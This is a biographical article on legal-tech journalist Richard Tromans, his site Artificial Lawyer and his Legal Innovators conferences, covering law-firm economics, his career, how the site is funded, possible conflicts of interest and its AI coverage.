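# Richard Tromans and Artificial Lawyer: a professional biography

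## Legal journalism and consulting before 2016

Richard Tromans is a journalist and consultant in London who has worked on the legal industry since 1999. In mid-2016 he founded Artificial Lawyer, a news site that he still runs. It mainly covers legal tech, the software and related services that people use to produce, manage or buy legal work, and especially AI. Before founding the site, Tromans spent seven and a half years in the legal trade press and more than six with consultancies that advise law firms.

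The UK legal industry took in £52.3 billion in 2024 and employed around 364,000 people in 2023, according to TheCityUK's *UK legal services 2025* (2025). Much of lawyers' daily work consists of reading and drafting text, which language models also do. A law firm considering an AI product hears about it largely from the company selling it. A trade reporter sees many products and talks to many buyers, so what the reporter covers, and how sceptically, can affect what lawyers believe the software can do.

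The legal tech industry seems to think Tromans has had some influence. In 2026 Relativity, which sells software for finding evidence among electronic documents, put him on its yearly list of 20 "AI Visionaries". Artificial Lawyer (2026) reported that he was the first member of the media on the list and that Relativity cited his "early and dedicated coverage of AI". His selection is decent evidence of his standing among legal tech companies, but weaker evidence of the quality of his coverage, since he writes about Relativity and its internal committee picks the names.

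### How a large law firm makes money

Artificial Lawyer describes the economics of law as central to its remit, and many of Tromans's later arguments about AI start from how commercial law firms make a profit.

Equity partners own the firm and share its profits. Associates work below them and are paid a salary. The firm usually charges clients by the billable hour, meaning for the time its lawyers spend on a matter, whatever the result. An associate's hours bring in more than the associate costs, and the difference goes to the partners. Partners' income therefore depends heavily on leverage, the number of junior lawyers the firm employs for each equity partner.

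As an invented example, suppose a partner bills 1,200 hours a year at £500 an hour. The partner brings in £600,000 and costs the firm £150,000 in office space and support, leaving £450,000. The partner's four associates each bill 1,600 hours at £250 an hour. Each brings in £400,000 and costs £220,000 in salary and overheads, leaving £180,000, or £720,000 for all four. Total profit is £1.17 million, and more than 60% of it comes from the associates' time.

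Suppose software takes over a quarter of the associates' hours, so that three associates can do the work of four. Much of this could be document review, which means reading large sets of documents to find the points that matter. If the firm still bills by the hour, it loses one associate's margin, and the partners' profit falls to £990,000 before the firm has paid for the software. If it had agreed a fixed price of £1.6 million for the associates' work, the same saving would raise their profit to £1.39 million.

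This partly explains why firms have been slow to buy. Jomati Consultants, a London consultancy where Tromans worked until 2014, later surveyed the use of AI to review contracts. According to the Law Gazette, it found that the technology could overturn law firms' pricing, with fixed prices as one option, but that many firms had looked hard at the business case and did not yet find it compelling. Tromans has put more emphasis on how comfortable firms' owners are. He told Ava Chisling (2017), in *#LegalTechLives with Richard Tromans, founder, TromansConsulting and Artificial Lawyer*, that talk of big challenges to the law firm model had gone on for years, "and then profits went up again", which tended to kill the idea that partners needed to change. The interview was for the blog of ROSS, a company that sold legal AI.

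Clients as well as partners can be attached to hourly billing. Legal Futures' *Law firms “frustrated by clients” over alternative fee models* reports that leaders of international firms told Thomson Reuters their existing clients seemed unwilling to move to other ways of paying. The firms had spent a good deal on pricing teams, but the use of alternative fees had stayed fairly steady.

Clients have other ways to put pressure on a firm's bill. A large company often has an in-house team of lawyers who do its legal work and hire outside firms. It can also send work to an alternative legal services provider (ALSP), a business that sells legal work but isn't a traditional law firm. This is often process-heavy work such as document review. If a client moves a quarter of the associates' hours to an ALSP, it hurts the partner in the example as much as the software does under hourly billing.

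### Trade reporting, 1999 to 2008

The exact dates of Tromans's early career come only from Stackforce's *Richard Tromans*, a copy of his own professional profile on a site that compiles such profiles. Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and veteran legal journalist, noted the arrival of Artificial Lawyer in July 2016 and named the same four earlier employers, without dates. The two accounts are about ten years apart, but Ambrogi had been in touch with Tromans and may have got the history from him, so the confirmation is only partly independent. Chisling's introduction in August 2017 and an author biography by Thomson Reuters both put Tromans's time in the legal sector at over 18 years, which fits the profile's starting date of March 1999.

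The profile is almost the only source for the years before that. From 1990 to early 1999, Tromans held a long series of short jobs in the UK, Greece and Australia. He trained as a news reporter on the *Camden New Journal* and other London local papers, and taught English as a foreign language in all three countries. He also unloaded trucks and managed a mountain bike shop. The profile doesn't date these jobs individually. In an interview for Juro's *Legal Innovators conference* (2019), Tromans traced his interest in educating lawyers about technology back to his English teaching.

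He worked from March 1999 to March 2004 at *Legal Week*, a British trade paper that covered law firms as businesses. Only the profile gives his title as International Editor. Two other sources confirm that he worked there. Ambrogi mentions "editorial roles" at the paper, and The Global Legal Post calls him a former *Legal Week* journalist.

Tromans had the international brief at a busy time. He later told Sam Bock, in *Plotting the Trajectory of Legal Tech with Richard Tromans*, that he had seen the industry go through three phases. The first was rapid globalisation in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when firms expanded abroad. In the second, after 2009, clients pushed back on cost, which helped alternative legal service providers (ALSPs) to grow. The third, which he calls the "New Wave" of legal tech, began in about 2016. Bock works in marketing at Relativity, but this part of the account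 does not particularly favour the company.

News reports from the time illustrate the first phase. Clifford Chance, one of the largest London firms, merged with the American firm Rogers & Wells on 1 January 2000. Within months the London firm Titmuss Sainer Dechert announced that it would merge with its own American partner, Anne Mizzi reported in *Giant mergers create international forces*. The big accountancy firms were building legal arms too. Tony Williams was central to both developments. According to a Law Gazette profile, he was Clifford Chance's worldwide managing partner, opposed the American merger, lost the argument and left to run Andersen Legal, the law network of the accountants Arthur Andersen. That network collapsed in 2002 after the bankruptcy of Enron, an Andersen audit client. Williams then set up Jomati, and seven years later Tromans went to work for him.

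Tromans's profile shows nothing between March 2004 and October 2005. The Global Legal Post reported that when he announced a sabbatical from Artificial Lawyer in 2022, he described a "long-term life-cycle" of taking a big chunk of time off at around the five-year mark. His five years at *Legal Week* followed by a gap of a year and a half fits that description, though no source records what he did then.

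He returned as a senior writer at *The European Lawyer*, a job the profile dates from October 2005 to April 2008. The magazine covered both law and the business of law. A 2001 issue, from before his time, included pieces on European car distribution rules and the proposed Community patent, and a long feature on British firms expanding into Europe, according to the European Sources Online catalogue.

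At least one article from this period survives online under his name. *2007's rising tide* (Tromans and Fleming, 2007), the first of two parts, reviews the year's main events among Europe's law firms. The surviving text is mostly the passage on Russia, which opens with the coming elections and then turns to the market. Mergers and property work were booming and firms were hiring, but skilled lawyers were scarce, and managing partners faced very high salaries and steep overheads. One partner in Moscow told the magazine that only firms doing high-quality work would survive the cost pressure. The article also covers Russian firms trying to move away from structures built around their founders.

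The article contains hardly any law. It covers who is growing, what lawyers cost and how ownership affects a firm's prospects, and Tromans later asked much the same questions about AI. One article is limited evidence, and two people wrote it, so no particular sentence is certainly his. The copy is also incomplete and comes from the website of EPAM, a Russian law firm that the passage describes fairly positively.

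The beat was also common. A month earlier, James Illman (2007) had covered similar ground for *Legal Week* in *New breed of indies breaking the mould in continental Europe*, which described young, entrepreneurial firms springing up across the continent. Tromans had learned an established kind of journalism, and his later work differed by applying it to software.

### From reporting to consulting, 2008 to 2015

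In April 2008 Tromans moved to Hildebrandt International, which his profile describes as the former strategy consulting arm of Thomson Reuters. He worked in its Strategic Intelligence Group until July 2009. Ambrogi describes him as a report editor there, while the profile lists him only as a member of the group. None of the accounts of his career names a report he edited there.

Tromans joined Jomati in October 2009 and stayed for just over five years, his longest spell with any employer. Jomati advises law firms, barristers' chambers and in-house teams on strategy, according to LexisNexis' *Tony Williams*, and in 2012 it won a Queen's Award for international trade. Its clients included both small domestic firms and international ones. Williams told the Law Gazette that a partnership's problems often began with a miscommunication that had festered, and that firms commonly failed to plan for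 succession. Williams fondly remembered drawing up a development plan for a young firm, which came back about ten years later, having done everything in the plan, to ask what to do next.

Tromans's profile lists him as a strategy consultant at Jomati. He was also head of research there, according to Ambrogi and the biography Tromans wrote for his own consultancy. These were the years of his second phase, when clients were resisting high bills and alternative legal service providers (ALSPs) were taking work from law firms. He now saw these changes as an adviser to the firms.

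In November 2014, the month he left according to the profile, Jomati released *Civilisation 2030: The Near Future for Law Firms*. Jomati's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Civilisation 2030*, lists the three forces the report examined as demographics, the growth of very large cities, and AI together with robotics. The section on AI got the attention. Jomati thought that workplace robots and their AI systems could be in general production by 2030, and that each bot would eventually do the work of a dozen low-level associates. Firms would then need far fewer associates, and the largest commercial firms would be hit hardest. According to Legal Futures' *artificial intelligence will cause “structural collapse” of law firms by 2030* (2014), the report also said that firms would still have to hire young lawyers because they need people who will one day win clients. But those lawyers would earn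 the firm much less in their first years, once software had taken over most of the work then done by lawyers up to three years qualified.

Law Times' *Associates threatened by artificial intelligence* gives the report's figures. A bot good enough to work independently in a leading firm would cost about $500,000 to license at first, while the junior lawyers who did such work earned around $100,000. If both figures are annual, the bot saves money once it replaces more than five of them. Williams told the paper that AI would end up "completely upending the traditional associate leverage model", but Eric Apps, a Toronto lawyer who had also run an analytics software company, thought that AI was a long way from threatening leverage. David Holme, who ran a legal outsourcing company, expected investment to reach law late because the industry is fairly small and very fragmented.

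The public record doesn't show how much of the thinking in this report was Tromans's. He was Jomati's head of research and later covered the same subject in Artificial Lawyer, but neither Legal Futures nor Law Times names him. Law Times refers only to "the authors" and quotes Williams. Tromans's own account doesn't support a link between the report and Artificial Lawyer either. He told Bock that he had always been interested in technology, but that his interest in legal tech only really grew in 2015, when he saw a surge of AI and automation products. It is safe to conclude only that he worked for five years at a firm that was thinking seriously about AI and leverage by 2014.

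After another gap of about seven months, Tromans started his own firm, TromansConsulting, in June 2015. This is consistent with his telling Juro that by the summer of 2016 he had "recently launched" a consulting business. The firm advises on strategy and innovation, including the adoption of AI. He told Bock that in practice this included advising on where a firm should put its time and money, how its use of technology affects its market position, and how to set up and govern an innovation team. No client is named in these interviews, so the size of the practice is hard to judge.

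He told Chisling that a firm choosing technology should ask its own lawyers what causes them trouble, ask its clients the same question, and begin where the answers overlap. Clients had to get more value, he said, but the lawyers who own the firm also needed a return, "otherwise it's not going to fly". He also wanted managing partners to lead AI projects themselves, and argued that treating AI as an IT matter was like treating a merger as mainly a matter for the personnel department. This is a strategy consultant's view of AI, and it treats AI as the kind of problem that firms hire strategy consultants to solve.

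Tromans kept the consultancy going after he launched Artificial Lawyer in mid-2016, so he was advising law firms on whether and how to adopt AI while reporting on the companies that wanted to sell it to them.

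## Artificial Lawyer: a news site run by one person

Tromans traces the site to a product demonstration at RAVN Systems, a London company that sold AI for document review. He visited in the summer of 2016, about a year after he set up his consultancy. He told Juro in 2019 that he "was blown away" and wrote a blog post about it. The post drew a lot of interest, so he did more research, found far more going on than he had expected, and started Artificial Lawyer to cover it.

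In *AI in the law*, his essay about the visit, Tromans gave the example of a property company that needs a law firm to check 1,000 leases. Different lawyers drafted the leases over many years, so the same obligation can be worded in many ways. RAVN's software first learned the wordings, then searched all the documents and pulled out linked details such as dates and sums of money. At the demonstration, it ran on a laptop and processed 40 pages of leases in less than two minutes. Tromans guessed that a paralegal would need about three minutes a page, or two hours for the same 40 pages. He wrote that RAVN and its clients had found the software more accurate than human readers, but he gave no figures. He concluded that large-scale leverage in law firms might be ending.

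The order of events is slightly unclear. Legal Futures' undated copy of the essay ends with a note that Tromans "also blogs at Artificial Lawyer", so either the blog already existed when the essay appeared there or someone added the note later. In the simpler account he gave Chisling in 2017, he could feel that something massive was about to happen and nobody seemed to be covering AI and law in detail every day, so he "got up one morning and started the site". He told Bock that he had hoped for perhaps a handful of readers.

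His claim about the gap in coverage is accurate only if read narrowly. Legal IT Insider, a legal technology news site, already existed, and Caroline Hill had been its editor-in-chief since 2014. Only days before Ambrogi announced Artificial Lawyer to his readers, he had written about two other new legal tech blogs. But a site that was mainly about AI and published on most working days does seem to have been unusual.

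### June or July 2016?

Tromans describes himself as founder "Since June 2016" and marks the site's birthday at the end of June, but Global Legal Post's *Artificial Lawyer to switch to ‘library mode’ while founder takes year-long sabbatical* dates the launch to July. The best evidence comes from accounts written at the time. In Artificial Lawyer's *A Summer Message* (2016), dated 1 August, Tromans told readers that the site had been running for "about a month", and Ambrogi wrote in July that it had been up for "just a few weeks". Both fit a launch in the last days of June or the first days of July.

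The July archive of Artificial Lawyer (2016) now begins on 21 July, but the site must have started earlier. Tromans posted the second chapter of a serial story on 28 July, and the first chapter isn't among the July posts, so it either dates from June or has since dropped out of the archive.

A later recollection makes June the more likely starting month. In a birthday post on Artificial Lawyer on 28 June 2023, Tromans recalled sitting by a swimming pool in the hills above Nice at about the same time of year in 2016 and deciding that "this little blog thing I'd started" might be worth taking seriously. If he remembers the season correctly, the blog was already up by late June.

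### The first weeks

The eight posts that survive from July 2016 appeared on six of the seven working days between the 21st and the 29th. One reported that the global law firm Dentons was working with RAVN to examine contracts that Brexit might affect, and another that RAVN had hired a chief strategy officer. Three more were about smart contracts, which are agreements written as code so that a computer can carry out some of their terms automatically. Another covered a survey by the insurer Travelers, which found that 23% of the leading UK firms it asked were already using AI.

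In August, after a two-week break, Artificial Lawyer (2016) published interviews with Noah Waisberg, co-founder of RAVN's rival Kira Systems, and the Canadian legal consultant Jordan Furlong, as well as a report on an Edinburgh start-up that built legal chatbots. In Artificial Lawyer's *Legal Market Embraces AI* (2016), Tromans counted at least 22 major law firms that publicly acknowledged using AI.

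Other people wrote for the site almost from the start. In his August message, Tromans asked readers for articles. Zeev Fisher, chief executive of the project management company Pekama, wrote a guest post with Tromans's help. Within its first two months, the site was publishing company news, friendly interviews and articles by people with something to sell, and it still publishes all three.

The fiction didn't last in the same way. In the second chapter of Artificial Lawyer's *Turing & Partners, The AI-Enabled Law Firm*, managing partner Elon Turing flies to Tokyo to see a client, Mrs Koto, who died some years ago. An AI that her team trained on her memories and habits for over 20 years still runs her company. Most countries have banned such hybrids because nobody can say who is legally responsible for their decisions. Turing discovers that Mrs Koto has been getting secrets from another company's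 in-house legal AI, tries to withdraw from the case, then learns that his firm has lost its biggest client. The story also includes jokes about the legal business. Turing has a single associate, in line with the RAVN essay's predictions, and his AI assistant prepares a press release in case a "journo-bot" calls from the legal press.

### How Tromans runs it

In November 2022 Tromans wrote on Artificial Lawyer that he was the only person who worked there. Apart from "the sponsored think pieces that people provide", he wrote every article and recorded every video. He also sold the advertising and did the accounts, editing, design and basic technical work. He got up at 6.15 every morning to write. He had considered hiring someone to run the site while he was away, but decided that he would still have to read and edit everything, so he might as well carry on himself.

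By 2019 Artificial Lawyer had a jobs page, a technology directory and an education page as well as news. That year Tromans told Bock that he had just hired a news reporter, Irene Madongo, who was "doing great work". By November 2022 he was working alone, though neither account covers when or why she left.

Tromans started with AI and smart contracts, but the "about" page of Artificial Lawyer now describes a site about "changing the business of law", which includes new kinds of legal business and better ways of organising people, as well as software. He told Juro that the site had never been for IT specialists, and that it covered neither the code behind a product nor the law itself. According to the "about" page, the site also supports people who are driving change in the legal sector. This makes it partly a campaigning publication, so its coverage is likely to focus more on what a new product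 might do than on the case for leaving things alone.

Artificial Lawyer's terms allow others to reuse only an article's title, a link and at most one line of description without permission. They forbid summarising articles or combining them with other material, "via LLM or with any other technology or method". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. Tromans has encouraged lawyers to use AI in some form since 2016, but his income depends on people visiting his site, and a good enough summary would give them less reason to visit.

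Video is a substantial part of the output. The channel has more than 160 videos. According to Artificial Lawyer's *AL TV Library*, a standard product walk-through takes five to ten minutes, often with one of the company's founders. Interviews run for up to about 25 minutes.

### Advertisers, clients and coverage

Artificial Lawyer is free to read, and its known income comes from the industry it covers. Companies and law firms can pay for advertising, articles, detailed product walkthroughs, and webinars that Tromans chairs and promotes to his readers. He does not give a revenue figure in any of his accounts of the business, so there is no way to tell how much the site depends on any one company.

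Tromans also works as a consultant. In 2019 he confirmed to both Juro and Bock that he was still advising law firms, and in 2022 he said he might take a few consulting jobs during his year off if he had time. In the site's first summer he signed his message to readers with his consultancy's email address. He has written about AI adoption for the blog of Thomson Reuters, a large legal information and software company that he also covers on his site. His consulting clients are not public, so readers can't check whether he has written about any of them.

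Tromans both writes the news for Artificial Lawyer and sells its advertising. When he returned to work in 2024, he joked that "the editorial and advertising teams (also known as me)" could be reached at a single email address. Many trade publications depend on advertising from the companies they report on, but larger ones usually have different people sell the ads and write the news, and the reporter may not know who is about to buy.

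He discloses a good deal. In the RAVN essay, he told readers that the company had invited him, and he named two competitors. Artificial Lawyer's *Product Walk Throughs 2021* labels videos with Neota Logic, vLex and ContractPodAi as sponsored, and its *AL TV Videos 2024* labels two more. He also says openly that he sells the advertising himself. He promises to judge all ideas for videos on their merit and their relevance to the audience.

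These labels show which items a company paid for, but not whether advertisers get kinder coverage in later news stories. The "about" page has rules on copyright and readers' comments but none on conflicts of interest. Nobody asked Tromans about the question in his interviews with Juro, Bock or Chisling, and he didn't raise it. All three interviews appeared on the blogs of companies that sold legal software. No one in these accounts alleges that an advertiser or client has bought favourable coverage.

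### The sabbatical, January 2023 to April 2024

Tromans stopped publishing daily news in January 2023, after six and a half years, and began a sabbatical that he dates from 10 January. The site went into what he called "Library Mode". The archive stayed free to read, companies could still advertise, and he posted updates about his conferences, which continued. His main project was a novel, which he had planned and researched by June 2023 and hoped to start writing in July. He noted with some surprise that people were still viewing the old articles and videos many thousands of times a month.

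Tromans had started the site because nobody seemed to be covering legal AI every day. Unluckily, his 15-month break began just as most lawyers were becoming interested in it. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, within days of his announcement, and generative AI spread through law firms while he was away. Joanna Goodman later wrote in the Law Gazette that commercial firms had gone from trying out AI to building it into their systems "with astonishing speed".

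Tromans discussed ChatGPT with Abramowitz in a 2023 podcast, *From AI & ChatGPT to the Future of the Billable Hour*, and wrote at least one piece on generative AI for the site. But in his birthday post, where readers might have expected his views on it, he reminded them that he was on sabbatical.

In November 2022, Tromans promised only that he would return in 2024. In June 2023 he specified April, the start of the British financial year, and regular publication resumed on 10 April 2024. In *Artificial Lawyer is Back*, he promised a "Middle Way" between opposing AI and welcoming all of it.

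The market had changed a great deal. In late May, six weeks after his return, Artificial Lawyer (2024) reported that the law firm Irwin Mitchell had chosen a generative AI product from LexisNexis, and that the legal AI company Harvey had formed a partnership with the French model developer Mistral. That week he also covered a Stanford University paper that criticised the generative AI tools of Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. His first headline called the study "problematic" and his second called it a "debacle". The second article included replies from both companies and a comment from the Stanford group, but the headlines showed that he sided with the companies.

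### The site in 2026

By early November 2026 the home page of Artificial Lawyer (2026) ran to 445 pages of ten posts each, or nearly 4,450 posts. That is about two per working day since the site began, excluding the sabbatical, although the total includes guest posts and conference announcements. The ten newest posts covered less than a week. In them, Tromans wrote about plans by Harvey and its competitor Legora to sell shares to the public, and interviewed Microsoft about its new Copilot for Legal. He also reported that two AI-based law firms, Vetta and Scissero, were trying to recruit lawyers and acquire assets from the long-established New York firm Weil Gotshal, and Scissero had told him of its plans directly.

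Guest articles still come largely from people in the business. In March 2026 Artificial Lawyer (2026) ran one by the chief executive of TransLegal on how legal AI fails across borders, and another by the chief executive of Chamelio on why legal AI needs memory. The site opens such pieces with the writer's name, job and company. In January Artificial Lawyer (2026) published an analysis by Raymond Blyd, head of the data company LegalComplex, that put investment in legal tech at $5.99 billion for 2025.

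The launch of Claude for Legal on 12 May 2026 illustrates how Tromans handles a big story. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was offering lawyers tools for particular practice areas and connections to the software they already used. The ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers* reported the basic facts from the company's press release: 12 plug-ins and links to 20 legal platforms.

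In Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Legal Launches, May Reshape the Legal Tech World*, Tromans argued that lawyers had until then mostly used legal tech products that ran on models like Claude in the background. Now they might start their work in Claude itself, and legal tech companies would supply it with data and extra tools. He acknowledged that some of the offering wasn't new, but called Anthropic's move "an incredible and unprecedented accomplishment".

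He also asked two companies with a lot to lose whether the centre of legal tech had moved, and both disagreed with him. Winston Weinberg, Harvey's chief executive, said it hadn't, and that Harvey had long expected to compete with the companies that make the models. Joel Hron, chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, argued that where a lawyer started work mattered less than whether the result was accurate and defensible. Both men were defending their own products, but their answers gave readers a serious alternative to Tromans's view.

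The accompanying interview with Anthropic's Mark Pike, which also ran separately as Artificial Lawyer's *AL Interview* (2026), was much softer. Tromans asked about strategy, customer numbers and feedback, staffing and pricing. He didn't ask about hallucinations (false output that an AI system presents as fact) or client confidentiality. Pike said use of Claude at the law firm Freshfields had grown by about 500% in six weeks, and the published interview has no follow-up question about the starting level. A labelled advertisement for Tromans's own conferences appears in the middle of the news story.

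### Recognition

Artificial Lawyer received its most independent honour early, when the ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, included it in its Web 100 for 2017. ABA Journal (2017) describes the list as its editors' choice of the year's best online media about law, with 50 blogs, 25 podcasts and 25 Twitter accounts. According to Socially Aware, a law blog that had made the list in the two previous years, readers and judges from outside the magazine nominated blogs, and the judges also helped with the final choice. The entry for Tromans's site in ABA Journal (2017) quotes Ambrogi's praise for its "thoughtful, timely coverage". Tromans's "about" page is the only source for the site's inclusion in the Web 100 for 2018, and it also mentions a place among Thomson Reuters' top ten sources on legal tech in March 2017.

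The software company Relativity included Tromans in its AI Visionaries list in March 2026. Its own committee chooses the list from nominations. The other 2026 choices included people from Google, Walmart and Clifford Chance. Relativity described the list as recognition of a sustained contribution and "not a prize", and linked its choice of Tromans to Artificial Lawyer's tenth anniversary. He reported the news on the site with an interview in which he asked Relativity why it had chosen him.

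## The Legal Innovators conferences and other ventures

Legal Innovators is a series of conferences for people who build, buy and use legal tech. Tromans launched it through Artificial Lawyer in 2019 with a one-day event in London, and by 2026 it had expanded to San Francisco, New York and Paris. He chairs the conferences, and the events company Cosmonauts organises them.

### Who does what, and who pays

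Tromans writes on Artificial Lawyer that the series began with an evening chat in Shoreditch, east London, with Timo, his main contact at Cosmonauts. Artificial Lawyer's *Great Speakers at Legal Innovators UK Conference* (2023) states that Artificial Lawyer created the event and Cosmonauts organises it. Tromans later added that he has no part in Cosmonauts' other events, such as Future Lawyer Week.

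Tromans sells the advertising on his site himself, but Cosmonauts' staff handle conference sponsorship and requests to speak, which gives him a little distance from that money. His posts still invite companies to become sponsors and give the email addresses to write to, and in May 2026 Artificial Lawyer ran the names of the leading Paris sponsors as a story. How he and Cosmonauts divide the income is not public.

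In its sponsor entry on the website of another conference, LegalTechTalk, Cosmonauts calls itself an "in-person marketplace" that connects technology vendors with decision-makers from law firms and corporate legal teams. It planned more than 20 conferences and 12,000 attendees for 2026, or roughly 600 people per event.

The ticket rules fit that description. For the Paris conference, Tromans offered free passes to senior people from law firms and in-house teams, who had to apply and be accepted (Tromans, 2026, *Legal Innovators Paris*). Vendors and consultants had to apply "the usual way", and vendors who wanted to sponsor and exhibit had their own contacts at Cosmonauts. The year before, the New York conference had offered law firms and in-house teams free entry, with breakfast, lunch and evening drinks included (Tromans, 2025, *Best of Legal Tech at Legal Innovators New York*). So vendors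 probably cover most of the cost in return for access to possible customers, much as they do at Artificial Lawyer.

Besides chairing the conferences, Tromans promotes them to Artificial Lawyer's readers. On eight of the ten working days from 3 to 14 November 2025, he published at least one post that advertised the conferences or reported on them. These posts included Artificial Lawyer's *Legal Innovators UK Starts Tuesday + FAQ* (2025), which answered practical questions, and a series about the New York conference, such as *Great Speakers at Legal Innovators NY* (Tromans, 2025). Many of his weekly news round-ups also open and close with invitations to the conferences.

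### From one day in London to four cities

Artificial Lawyer announced the series on 20 March 2019 and scheduled the first conference, the site's first all-day event, for 11 October in London. In April it named Clarilis as headline sponsor. Clarilis sells document automation software, which drafts routine legal documents from templates and a user's answers. The site published the announcement among its other posts and called Clarilis a "pioneer". In the weeks before the conference, it interviewed several speakers, including the heads of innovation at the law firms Freshfields and Linklaters.

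Conferences stopped during the pandemic. In April 2021 Artificial Lawyer told readers that they were "coming back to life" and asked what safety measures people wanted. In June it reported a survey in which 70.6% of respondents felt confident about meeting in person. Tromans was already describing the San Francisco conference as one of his two flagship events, but it was first held in 2022. He said it did well enough to expand to two days in June 2023. By 2022 the London conference also lasted two days, one for law firms and one for in-house teams, and most later events have kept that pattern. Both cities had a conference in 2023, during his sabbatical from the site.

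The biggest expansion came in 2025, when the London conference added a third day, on litigation, and moved to a larger venue, the Minster Building in the City. Artificial Lawyer's name also appeared in advertisements on the London Underground. Tromans said more than 1,000 people came, well above the average Cosmonauts expected for its 2026 events. He didn't explain whether someone who attended on all three days counted once or three times.

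The New York conference followed two weeks later, on 19 and 20 November. Cosmonauts' *Legal Innovators New York*, the event's own website, advertises more than 700 participants, 45 speakers and 15 exhibitors. In April 2026, the site was promoting the second New York conference while still describing the first, so these figures could be a count from 2025 or a target for 2026. They and the London figure all come from the business itself.

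Tromans planned four conferences for 2026, and at least three of them went ahead:

- **San Francisco, 10 and 11 June.** The speakers included people from OpenAI, Google, Meta and the start-up investor Y Combinator, Tromans reported afterwards.
- **Paris, 24 and 25 June.** This was the first Legal Innovators event aimed at the wider European market. CLOC's *Legal Innovators Europe* gives the venue as the Pullman hotel by the Eiffel Tower. CLOC, an association for people who manage the running of in-house legal teams, was a partner and had some passes for its members.
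- **London, 4 and 5 November.** Tromans had intended to keep the litigation day, but by April the Legal Innovators website for the UK listed only two days. On the opening morning, Artificial Lawyer published a chart on the history of generative AI in law, which he planned to use in his remarks as chair.

New York was due to follow on 17 and 18 November.

Attendance in 2026 is harder to judge than in 2025. In Artificial Lawyer's *Lexis $$$, Spellbook / Google, Legal Innovators Nordics* (2026), Tromans called the Paris conference "very well attended" but gave no number. The only exact figure connected with it is the 51 guests listed on the Cosmonauts booking page for a breakfast discussion under the Legal Innovators Paris name. The organisers have scheduled a new conference in Stockholm for April 2027 and a second one in Paris for that June. Those plans are better evidence of demand than Tromans's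 description, though sponsors can cover a conference's costs without a very large audience.

### What the conferences are for

Tromans has consistently presented the events as a place where people who use legal tech compare notes. In Artificial Lawyer's *legal innovators uk where great conversations happen* (2023), he wrote that the audience included people who make "strategic choices and buying decisions", which led to good questions, and that as chair he would make sure those questions were answered. In Artificial Lawyer's *Legal Innovators UK, Clio, Chamelio, Aloi +* (2026), he argued that legal innovation needs the views of both law firms and their clients, which is why each group has its own day but can attend both.

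He also treats the conferences as a yearly test of how much lawyers use AI. In Artificial Lawyer's *It's Finally Happening* (2025), he admitted that at every previous event even speakers who strongly favoured AI had talked mostly in theory, because so few of their colleagues were using it. He thought this changed in November 2025, when speaker after speaker described practical experience. He found closing that event emotional.

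That admission about the earlier years is fairly persuasive, since he was selling tickets to those events at the time. His conclusion about 2025 is weaker evidence. He was struck by the speakers' unanimous support for AI, but people who agree to speak at a conference called Legal Innovators are likely to support it. He wrote in the same post that Artificial Lawyer was "campaigning for change" and that Legal Innovators rested on the same idea. He did not think the whole market had changed, since only parts of law firms and in-house teams were fully engaged.

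### The London programme in 2025

The London conference of 2025 is the best documented. In Artificial Lawyer's *Learnings From Legal Innovators* (2025), Tromans described the talks he found most memorable. Anton Carniaux, until recently Microsoft's general counsel in France, argued that lawyers should automate some tasks and use AI to support the people doing others. Kerry Westland of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard said in her keynote that adopting AI meant making many separate improvements across a firm. Bert Vries of CMS, another law firm, suggested that lawyers learn nearly all they will ever know about the job in their first eight years.

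Some speakers were more concrete. Marcelo Moura of Mishcon de Reya explained that Brazilian judges had used advanced technology for years because their legal system produces so many cases. Ben Allgrove of Baker McKenzie said that law firms are businesses and that AI has to sustain or raise their profits, adding, "I am here for the money!" Timo of Cosmonauts described turning to ChatGPT for help when his pet fish died.

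The sharpest disagreement was over whether anyone can measure the return on money spent on AI. Some speakers thought it was impossible, especially in a law firm that bills by the hour, where finishing sooner can mean earning less. They preferred to talk about better working lives or more time for complex work. In-house speakers were more likely to think that AI without a measurable return was a waste of money. A company can count how many deals it completes, how quickly, and what revenue they bring in, so its lawyers have figures to measure against. Tromans expected this gap to last for some time.

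These talks only partly fit his stated aims. Both sides of the market were there and disagreed about something important, but most of what he reported was advice about strategy. His account of the talks gives no figures for hours saved, errors found or money earned, and neither of his two posts about the event mentions a question from the audience. The talks may have included all of these, since he was choosing highlights and told readers that they really needed to have been there.

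His choice of highlights also gives a misleading impression of who was on stage. He named 11 speakers, of whom six worked for law firms and none for a company that mainly sells legal software. Yet *Incredible Speakers at Legal Innovators UK* (Tromans, 2025), published before the event, listed eight such companies that were supplying speakers: Harvey, Legora, Spellbook, DeepJudge, August, LexisNexis, Disco and Jylo, with "many more" to come. The total number of speakers isn't clear, so we can't work out what share came from vendors or how many had employers that were also sponsors. Tromans may have found the vendors' talks less interesting than the lawyers'.

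Law firms can have a commercial interest in these events too. The New York website carries the logo of Latham & Watkins, and two of the five speakers featured on the site worked for the firm. The closing drinks reception was held at the firm's office.

The few accounts by other participants are short and quite general. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Legal Innovators London 2024* (2024) describes a panel on how language models could change how lawyers handle disputes. The panel stressed that the sector would have to collaborate for adoption to succeed. Mayer Brown's *Legal Innovators New York* (2025) previews a similar discussion, covering legal research, searching electronic documents for evidence, and software that predicts case outcomes. Both firms were publicising their own speakers.

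### Videos and webinars

Vendors' own staff usually demonstrate the software in the product walk-throughs on AL TV, Tromans's video channel. In one that Artificial Lawyer carried in November 2025, Charlie Serocold of LawVu showed how the company's product handles new requests to an in-house legal team. Another LawVu walk-through, in June 2026, covered a tool for drafting contracts. The videos quickly show lawyers what a product looks like and what it is supposed to do, but they are less useful for finding out where it fails, since the presenter chooses the examples.

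The channel's interviews often feature what Tromans calls NewMods, new law firms built around AI from the start. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal Innovators Paris, Crosby, LawVu +* (2026) introduced an interview with Ryan Daniels, co-founder of the NewMod Crosby. Crosby had provided a speaker for the New York conference seven months earlier, and Zach Abramowitz had cited it in his London talk that same month as a model of what a small team could do.

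Webinars involve many of the same companies. In December 2025 Tromans was due to chair one for LexisNexis on creating a culture of innovation, with speakers from two law firms, a consultancy and LexisNexis, according to Artificial Lawyer's *GPT 5.1, Harvey, LexisNexis, WK M&amp;A, GitLaw, Legal Innovators NY +* (2025). In September 2026 he had two in two days. The first, led by the chief executive of the contract software company LegalOn, discussed whether AI might increase the work of in-house lawyers. Businesses have always rationed their legal questions because answers are slow and expensive, so cheaper answers could lead people to ask all the questions they had held back.

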